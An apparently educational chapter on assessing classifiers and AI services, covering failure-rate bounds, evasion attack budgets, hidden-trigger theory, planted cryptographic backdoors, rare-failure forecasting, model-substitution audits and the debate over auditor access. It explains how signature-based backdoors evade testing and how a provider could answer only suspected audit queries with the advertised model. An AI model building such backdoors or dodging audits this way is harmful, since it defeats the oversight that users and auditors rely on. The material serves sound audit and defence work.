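Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and also works for subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 messages were parcel-delivery scams, the limit for those scams is 4.9%, compared with 0.1% for all the messages. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a drug doesn't cause an effect because no cases were found. Readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

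The formula also works in reverse, to plan a test. To meet a failure of frequency $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \eta$, an assessor needs about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

draws. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works this out for a failure that affects one input in 1,000. The first one turns up after 1,000 draws on average, but a 95% chance of seeing one takes 2,996 draws and a 99% chance takes 4,606. For a failure ten times rarer, a 95% chance takes some 30,000.

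These calculations assume that the texts are drawn independently. An assessor who tests 100 edited versions of each of 30 comments sends 3,000 texts, but if failures depend mainly on the original comment, the effective sample size is closer to 30 and the limit is closer to 9.5%.

### When an attacker chooses the text

The limit applies only to the population the assessor sampled. If the assessor picked the 3,000 messages at random from last month's mail, the result predicts errors on similar mail. A spammer who edits a message until it gets through isn't sampling at random, so the client can't use the 0.1% to estimate the spammer's chances.

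A random sample of the possible edits can miss those that fool the model. If an assessor tried a random 3,000 of the 1,159,201 versions of the 20-word message counted earlier, and the model got them all right, more than 1,100 versions could still fool it. A search guided by the model's scores, like TextFooler's on the film review, might find one within a few hundred queries.

The assessor can instead sample the starting texts. They draw abusive comments at random, run the same attack on each with the same query limit, and count each comment as one draw. If every attack fails, the rule of three limits that attack's success rate, at that budget, on that population. The choice of budget then matters a great deal. This is how far 20,000 queries go:

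| Queries per comment | Comments attacked | Upper limit if every attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 200 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 13.9% |

The 0.75% figure looks best but is the least useful for judging what a determined attacker could do, because with 50 queries TextFooler couldn't finish testing the replacements for even one word of a 20-word comment. An assessor should take the number of queries per comment from the threat model, then attack as many comments as the total number of queries allows.

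### Hidden triggers

Srivastava asks how wrong a tester can be when failures are rarer in the test than in real use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that a company tests on few snowy roads, and that a customer then drives only in a snowy region. In his model, failures happen only on a hidden set of inputs called triggers, and four quantities matter:

- $m$ is the number of queries.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of triggers among the test inputs.
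- $\delta$ is the smallest share of triggers among the inputs in real use.
- $L$ is the gap between the model's average loss on triggers and on other inputs, where loss runs from 0 to 1. For a filter that is always wrong on triggers and always right elsewhere, $L = 1$.

The tester tries to estimate the model's average loss in real use. A passive tester draws the $m$ inputs independently from the test distribution. Srivastava proves that, whatever method this tester uses to turn the answers into an estimate, the expected error in the worst case is at least

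$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof compares a safe model with one that has triggers. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no query hits a trigger, and the two models then give the same answers. Their losses in use differ by at least $\delta L$, so no estimate can be close to both. The factor of 1/4 could be raised to 1/2, because the distances from any estimate to the two true values add up to at least $\delta L$ and therefore average at least $\delta L/2$.

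Suppose that triggers make up 0.01% of the test mail but 20% of the mail in a spam campaign, and that the filter is wrong only on triggers. The bound then falls slowly as the test grows:

| Queries | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 0.25 percentage points |

An adaptive tester chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. To make this useless, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs. Until the tester hits one, every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester picks it. The worst-case error is then at least

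$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon).$$

For the same filter and 1,000 queries, this comes to about 0.002 percentage points, roughly 1/2,000 of the passive bound. Triggers scattered over all inputs are rare in real use too, so $\delta$ drops out of the formula. The theorem therefore shows that choosing queries well doesn't help to find scattered triggers, but not that a tester who chooses well will badly misjudge the risk in use.

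Both bounds assume that the tester sees only outputs and has no sample of the inputs in real use. They also assume that the model's outputs exactly match a safe model's on every input except the triggers, so outputs on inputs near a trigger give no sign of it. Srivastava also assumes that the outputs on triggers are completely different from a safe model's, but the lower bounds don't need this, since subtler failures would only be harder to detect.

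Srivastava states that these worst cases don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers, and the attacks on real classifiers suggest that many weaknesses are much easier to find. TextFooler, for instance, uses small drops in the score to guide its search, and Srivastava's assumptions rule out such hints. Label-only attacks succeed because many adversarial texts lie close to texts that the model labels correctly. An assessor therefore can't use the theorems to justify a weak search. They also can't calculate a particular filter's risk from the formulas, because they don't know $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$.

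### Planted flaws that queries can't find

Someone who builds a model can create the worst case on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and could then sell this service to applicants.

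The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the model. If one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check sets the output. Otherwise the model behaves normally. In an email, the signature might be disguised as a long tracking code in a link.

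Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any training procedure if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the secret key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. "Efficient" excludes only methods whose running time grows too fast to be practical, such as trying every possible signature. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

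This result is stronger than Srivastava's adaptive bound because the triggers can be common in use. For example, a spammer with the key could sign every message. Srivastava also proves a similar theorem in which every input in real use is a trigger and a tester without the secret does almost no better than guessing. This theorem depends on the tester being unable to compute the function the model uses to recognise triggers.

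Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit to this kind of hiding. If an attacker plants the flaw only through the labels of training examples, the training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. This argument doesn't apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check, because the attacker builds it directly into the model. Kaneko's result also may not help an assessor who can only send queries, since they would first need examples of triggers.

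Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted developer has to assume the risk of a planted flaw. An assessor should therefore ask who trained the model, and state in the report that queries can't rule out such a flaw. None of this is a reason to suspect a filter that was trained honestly.

### Forecasting rare failures from scores

If the model returns scores, even a sample with no failures shows how close the model came to failing. A filter that gave every spam message a 1% probability of being legitimate is further from failing than one that gave several of them 45%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to predict failures too rare to appear in the sample.

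Jones and colleagues estimated the probability $p$ that each of many requests would make a language model behave in a certain harmful way. They found that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, $-\ln p$ for the riskiest request shrinks by a roughly constant factor. They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a sample and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

As an invented example, take 1,000 spam messages that a filter blocks correctly. The highest probability it gives to "legitimate" is 0.15, and the tenth highest is 0.05. For simplicity, the table uses only these two values to fit the pattern:

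| One message in | Probability of "legitimate" at least | $-\ln p$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 3.00 | sample |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.90 | sample |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 1.20 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.47 | 0.76 | forecast |

The probability exceeds 0.5, the threshold at which the filter would deliver a message, for about one message in 160,000. From the labels alone, the assessor could say only that fewer than one in 330 gets through.

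The forecast gives a much smaller number, but with a weaker guarantee. Jones and colleagues predicted how often requests would exceed a set probability that no request in the sample had reached. Their predictions were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while those of a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were off by a factor of thousands. They tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as the sample contained. Because their method uses only ten values, one unusual request can change the result considerably.

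Jones and colleagues studied models that generate text, so an assessor would need to check whether a classifier's highest scores follow the same pattern. The method also assumes that future messages come from the same population and that users don't adapt to the model. It can therefore forecast how much ordinary spam will get through, but not how often a spammer who edits messages will succeed.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare failures in stages. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, creates variations that are at least as severe, and repeats. The estimated probability of a failure is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the last group that fails. If the method keeps the worst 10% twice and 20% of the last group fails, the estimate is $0.1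 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.002$.

As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. But the method needs a graded measure of severity, which a label alone doesn't provide. Because the prompts are strings of tokens that the software derives from another language model, Eshra and colleagues present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

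With access to a model's internals, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one message may not hold for a reworded version.

### Checking the owner's own test

An assessor can also save queries by letting the model's owner do most of the work. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how to do this without trusting the owner. Suppose the owner claims that a particular attack succeeds on 5% of comments. The simplest version of the check works as follows:

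1. The assessor draws a large random sample of comments and sends it to the owner.
2. The owner runs the attack on every comment and reports each result.
3. The assessor checks that the reported results match the claimed 5%.
4. The assessor repeats the attack on a small random selection of the comments and rejects the claim if any result differs from the owner's.

Let $g$ be the gap between the largest error the assessor will accept in the claim and the smallest error the check must catch. The owner needs on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations and the assessor on the order of $1/g$. If the gap is one percentage point, the owner needs roughly 10,000 evaluations. A dishonest owner would have to falsify 1% of the results to shift the reported rate by one point. By the rule of three, 300 random checks catch at least one false result with 95% probability.

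This is especially useful if each evaluation requires a full attack and several human raters. If the comments come from real users, the assessor still has to collect all 10,000 or so, and Couteau and colleagues prove that in general no exchange with the owner can avoid this. If a public program instead generates the comments from a shared random seed, the assessor has to generate only those they check. The result then applies to the generated comments, which may differ from real ones.

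Step 4 assumes that an honest owner and the assessor get the same results, so if the attack makes random choices, both must use the same seed. Human judgments are harder to reproduce. Couteau and colleagues have a version of the check that tolerates disagreement, but for yes-or-no judgments the gap $g$ must be more than twice the share of comments on which the two sides disagree. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers mislabelled 11.2% of unchanged reviews. If the two sides disagreed that often, the gap would have to be more than about 22 percentage points for the check to work.

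The check also covers only the average success of the chosen attack. Couteau and colleagues note that it doesn't certify robustness against every permitted change, and that it assumes the owner doesn't modify the model during the audit.

### Wording the result

Every result should come with the access, the query budget, the attacks and the population that the assessor sampled. A finding for an invented comment filter might read:

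> From November 9 to 13, 2026, the assessor tested the comment filter through the public comment form, which shows only whether a comment appears. The assessor drew 100 comments at random from those that moderators removed in October. The filter blocked 92 of them in their original form. The assessor attacked these 92 with a label-only synonym attack and a rewriting loop, using at most 200 queries per comment across both attacks. Altered versions of 31 comments appeared, and at least two of three raters judged 23 of these versions still abusive. The attacks succeeded on 25% of the blocked comments (95% confidence interval: 17% to 35%). Better attacks or a larger budget could succeed more often. The appendix contains the 23 texts, each of which appeared in at least nine of ten repeat submissions. The filter blocked the original comments in all ten of their repeat submissions.

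A clean result needs the same details, with an upper limit in place of the success rate. It should also show that the attacks were working, for example by reporting how they did against another model:

> From November 9 to 13, 2026, the assessor tested the comment filter through the public comment form, which shows only whether a comment appears. The assessor drew 100 comments at random from those that moderators removed in October. The filter blocked 92 of them unaltered. The assessor attacked these with a label-only synonym attack and a rewriting loop, using at most 200 queries per comment across both attacks. No altered version appeared. With 95% confidence, these attacks succeed at this budget on fewer than 3.2% of removed comments that the filter blocks unaltered. With the same settings, they succeeded on 61 of 92 comments against a publicly available classifier. The result doesn't cover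 other attacks, larger budgets or other kinds of comment, and it can't rule out a flaw planted by the model's developer.

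## Whether the tested model is the one in service, and what more access adds

Test results for a comment filter apply to users' comments only if the operator runs the same filter the assessor tested. The filter can change soon after the test. Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and other operators may replace a whole model without telling anyone.

### How the model in service can change

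Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider could save money while still charging for the model it advertises. It could quantize the model, storing the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly alters the answers. It could also use a smaller model for all requests or for a random share of them. A provider that expects an audit could recognise likely test prompts and answer only those with the advertised model. Some unannounced changes have innocent causes, such as rerouting requests when a server is overloaded.

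The system around the model can also change while the model stays the same. A new spelling-correction step or a hidden instruction added to every request can alter as many decisions as a new model. Even a slight change matters for evasion, because many adversarial texts lie close to the border between two labels. If the border moves, some old attacks stop working and some new ones become possible.

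Simple checks don't establish whether the tested model is the one in service. A model's own account of its identity is unreliable. When Cai and colleagues gave three models a hidden instruction to call themselves LLaMA, the models usually did. Test scores can be too close to distinguish models. On a broad knowledge test, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantized version 77.8%. Comparing answers word for word can suggest a substitution where there is none. Even with random word choice turned off, outputs from commercial services never exactly matched a local copy's in 100 queries, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

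### The check as a hypothesis test

Let $P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the tested model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and let $P_{\text{api}}(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the service. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

$$H_0: \; P_{\text{api}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The assessor rejects the claim that the service runs the tested model if the returned texts would be too unlikely under that model. The test's false alarm rate is how often it rejects the claim when the model is unchanged, and its power is how often it detects a particular change. If the power is 30%, a service with that change would still pass 70% of the time.

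If a classifier always gives the same text the same label, an assessor can check whether it has changed by saving the labels of 300 random messages and sending the messages again later. If all the labels match, fewer than 1% of such messages have changed label, with 95% confidence. Resending adversarial texts could reveal a small change sooner, because they lie near the border between labels. However, in tests on image classifiers, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (*The Fingerprinting Paradox*, 2026) found that a dishonest provider can recognise queries chosen for their sensitivity and answer them with the original model.

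A language model that writes free text may answer differently each time, so the assessor has to compare distributions of answers.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use ordinary user prompts, which a provider can't easily pick out as an audit. The assessor needs a local copy of the advertised model and runs it with the same settings as the service. The test has five steps:

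1. Choose 100 prompts and send each to the service once.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy, or 10,000 in total.
3. Score every answer. The local copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. Ranks of 1, 1, 3 and 2 give a score of $(0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4 = 0.45$.
4. For each prompt, find the share of local answers that score below the service's answer, and break ties at random. This share is the rank statistic $r$.
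5. Test whether the 100 values of $r$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service uses the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. A substitute's answers tend to bunch up at certain positions. The last step measures this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where $r_{(1)}$ is the smallest of the $n$ values and $r_{(n)}$ the largest:

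$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

With four prompts, values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 and give $W = 0.02$. Values of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give $W = 0.51$, which is above the 5% cutoff of about 0.45, so the assessor would reject the null hypothesis.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that substituted from none to all of the answers, and averaged the test's power over that range. A test that cannot detect substitution and has a 5% false alarm rate would average 0.05.

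| Change to the model | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion | Gemma, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instructions that remove safeguards | – | 0.89–0.90 | 0.86–0.89 |

The test therefore can't detect 8-bit compression of Mistral or Gemma. The choice of prompts also matters. The figure for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.39 with everyday conversations to 0.14 with programming tasks.

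On live services, the test rejected Llama in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on a different graphics processor, it rejected them in only 6% to 9% of trials. The high rates show that the providers' texts differed from the local ones, but not that the providers had swapped the model. Such differences can have trivial causes. A competing test based on the MMD rejected Mistral at a third provider every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

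### Allowing for undisclosed settings

Honest providers vary the temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repeated words or add a default instruction, and they often don't publish these settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test a broader null hypothesis, that at least one legitimate configuration of the advertised model could have produced the answers. Their method relies on a difference in how the answers change, since new settings shift all of them together, while a provider that replaces some of them adds individual answers that look odd.

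The assessor sends 200 prompts once each and scores the answers with a local copy. Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of the token at position $t$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives it. Let $H_t$ be the surprisal that the copy would produce on average at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. At temperature $T$, the score of an answer is

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

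An answer with a total surprisal of 44, where the copy would average 32 with a variance of 9, scores $12/3 = 4$. The assessor then does the following:

1. Try temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and choose the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. This absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings.
2. Count the answers that still score above 3.
3. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, the assessor generates honest answers locally under 16 to 19 configurations, finds the count that each exceeds in at most 5% of simulated audits, and takes the largest.

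In the four settings that Mei and colleagues tested, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. If a provider uses another model for 10% of the answers, about 20 of the 200 are substitutes. With a threshold of 7, at least 8 answers have to stand out, so a substitute model that writes much like the original can easily go undetected.

The table shows the test's power when the provider advertises Qwen3.8-27B and substitutes 10% of the answers. Short answers have at most 30 tokens and use a fixed temperature, while long answers have up to 400 tokens and use the provider's default settings.

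| Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Short, 400 requests | Long, 200 requests | Long, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Previous version, from the developer's platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Older model that uses only part of its weights per token | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model of the same generation | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
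| DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When Gemma was the advertised model, the test's power at 200 requests was between 89% and 100%. The two rows for the previous version show the risk of relying on one kind of request. The same substitute went from fairly easy to catch to undetectable, probably because the two platforms served it with different settings. Even when the developer's version supplied a quarter of the long answers, a test with 400 requests caught it only 7% of the time.

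On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. An assessor who audited the service with the highest rate every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Assessors should therefore repeat the test on new prompts before accusing anyone. One audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

The low false alarm rate depends on the list of legitimate configurations. When Mei and colleagues left out the penalties for repeated words, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 26.9% of the audits with short answers. They also list some compressed versions as legitimate, and three Qwen services with 4-bit weights almost always passed. A customer who only wants the advertised model may accept that, but a security assessor may not, since compression can change which attacks work. The assessor could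 remove compressed versions from the list, though Mei and colleagues don't report how well the test would then detect them.

The developers of the rival method also ran the older rank-based test, with thresholds that allow for the same range of settings. It had no power against 10% substitution, but they had to adapt it to a broader question than it was built for.

Both tests need the advertised model's weights. Anyone can download the weights for Qwen or Gemma, but a private model can be tested this way only if its owner lends the assessor a reference copy. Without one, the assessor can save answers during the assessment and compare them with later ones. This may show that the service has changed since the assessment, but not whether the assessor received the same model as everyone else.

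Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities, where the provider returns them, are a much stronger signal than text, but using them still requires a reference copy of the model. They also tested a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. It reduced tokens per second by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The provider has to adopt the technology, and users then have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider.

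### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. Auditors can't try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones they think of. They can't study a filter separately from the model behind it with only this access, and they can see that something fails but not why. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.

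The table condenses Casper and colleagues' list of the techniques that each level of access allows. Each of the first four rows includes everything above it.

| Access | Techniques it allows |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets, manual attacks, attacks transferred from another model, searches without gradients |
| Grey-box | Attacks guided by the model's probabilities |
| "De facto" white-box, where the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy it | Attacks using gradients, attacks on internal representations, study of internal mechanisms, further training |
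| White-box | Copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box, meaning documents and data about the model | Reviews of methods and training data, use of source code, tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

Casper and colleagues count a model's output probabilities as inside information. But if a service shows them to every customer, an outsider can use them too, as in the TextFooler attack.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main reason is that only the finished model provides direct evidence of its behaviour. Models with the same training data, training procedure or architecture can behave very differently, so an auditor who sees only these can't conclude much about the model in use. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, can cover cases that haven't yet occurred, and can stay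 the same when the developer changes the architecture. That makes them easy to standardise and repeat.

These positions are compatible. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or practices and are not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues don't propose abandoning queries. They differ on how much access to add. Cen and Alur consider full access to the training process often unnecessary, because an audit that must work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want more access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny.

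Neither black-box nor white-box access proves that the tested model is the one in service. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this fails if the provider recognises the auditor's queries and sends them to another model. An auditor with white-box access has the same problem, because the service may not be running the weights the auditor was given.

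Cen and Alur also treat the audit as a hypothesis test and compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. If the audit presumes that a comment filter is sound, a small query budget favours the owner, because the assessor may find nothing. If it instead presumes that a given attack succeeds on at least 5% of comments, a small budget counts against the owner, who would need the attack to fail on 59 randomly chosen comments in a row to rebut the presumption.

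### What more access adds to evasion and extraction tests

Gradients are a weaker argument for white-box access with text than with images. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based attacks are harder with text, as HotFlip's weak results with whole words showed. The main benefit of having the weights is that the assessor can run the model locally as often as they like. An assessor who makes 200 queries per comment through the public form could make 20,000 on a local copy and see the raw scores that a defence may be hiding. If an attack on the local copy succeeds, the assessor should still send the finished text through the public form.

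Local access helps with extraction in the same way. The assessor can train copies on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers and plot how closely each matches the target, without paying for queries or triggering the provider's defences. The attack must not use the weights, because the test would then no longer measure what a thief could learn from the answers.

Access to the training data helps the assessor judge how much an extraction attack could improve. When He and colleagues copied a news classifier, the copy matched the original's accuracy only if they had queried the original with its own training texts. An outsider who finds similar texts could come closer to that accuracy. The assessor can also check which evasion tricks are missing from the data. If no training comment contains Cyrillic look-alike letters, for example, the assessor should try them early. As Cen and Alur's argument implies,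 the data only suggests where to look, and the assessor has to query the model to confirm a weakness.

Query logs are the most direct help in detecting a substituted model, since they can record which version answered each request and whether the service treated the assessor's account differently. The assessor must either trust the logs or check them against a private record of the queries. Logs also supply real messages for random samples and real traffic for measuring how often an extraction detector raises false alarms. Because they contain private messages, the owner may have to remove names or let the assessor work only on the owner's computers.

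The same attack success rate can lead to different conclusions, depending on the filter settings. Suppose that 60 of 100 altered comments fool a classifier, but a separate filter catches 50 of those because they contain look-alike characters. An assessor without inside access sees 10 comments get through and can't tell which component stopped the rest. With access to each component, the assessor would see that the classifier is weak and that the system depends on a filter that doesn't detect synonym substitutions. They could then test those substitutions and warn the owner that all 60 comments would get through if someone switched the filter off.

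Testing with more access therefore doesn't replace testing from outside. The 10% is what a user could have achieved with those comments, while the 60% applies to the classifier without its protection. Reporting only the 60% would exaggerate the danger from that attack.

### Grey-box and embedded arrangements

An owner can give an assessor many of these benefits without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the assessor's programs on the weights without letting anyone download them. The assessor could also work in a secure room at the company, under contracts that penalise leaks, or develop the tests on a mock model and send them to the owner to run on the real one.

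In a recent example of grey-box access, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it API access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, to a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The first matches the best current practice and would be the baseline. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would get more inside information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Because models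 change, each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they no longer do, and automated checks would monitor for changes between full audits.

In autumn 2026, two companies began letting evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's arrangement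 as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

These evaluators mostly study whether advanced models deceive or work against their developers, so their findings will have little bearing on spam filters. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The same term would suit much smaller assessments. In a contract to test a comment filter, for example, it would let the assessor publish which logs and settings the owner had refused to share.
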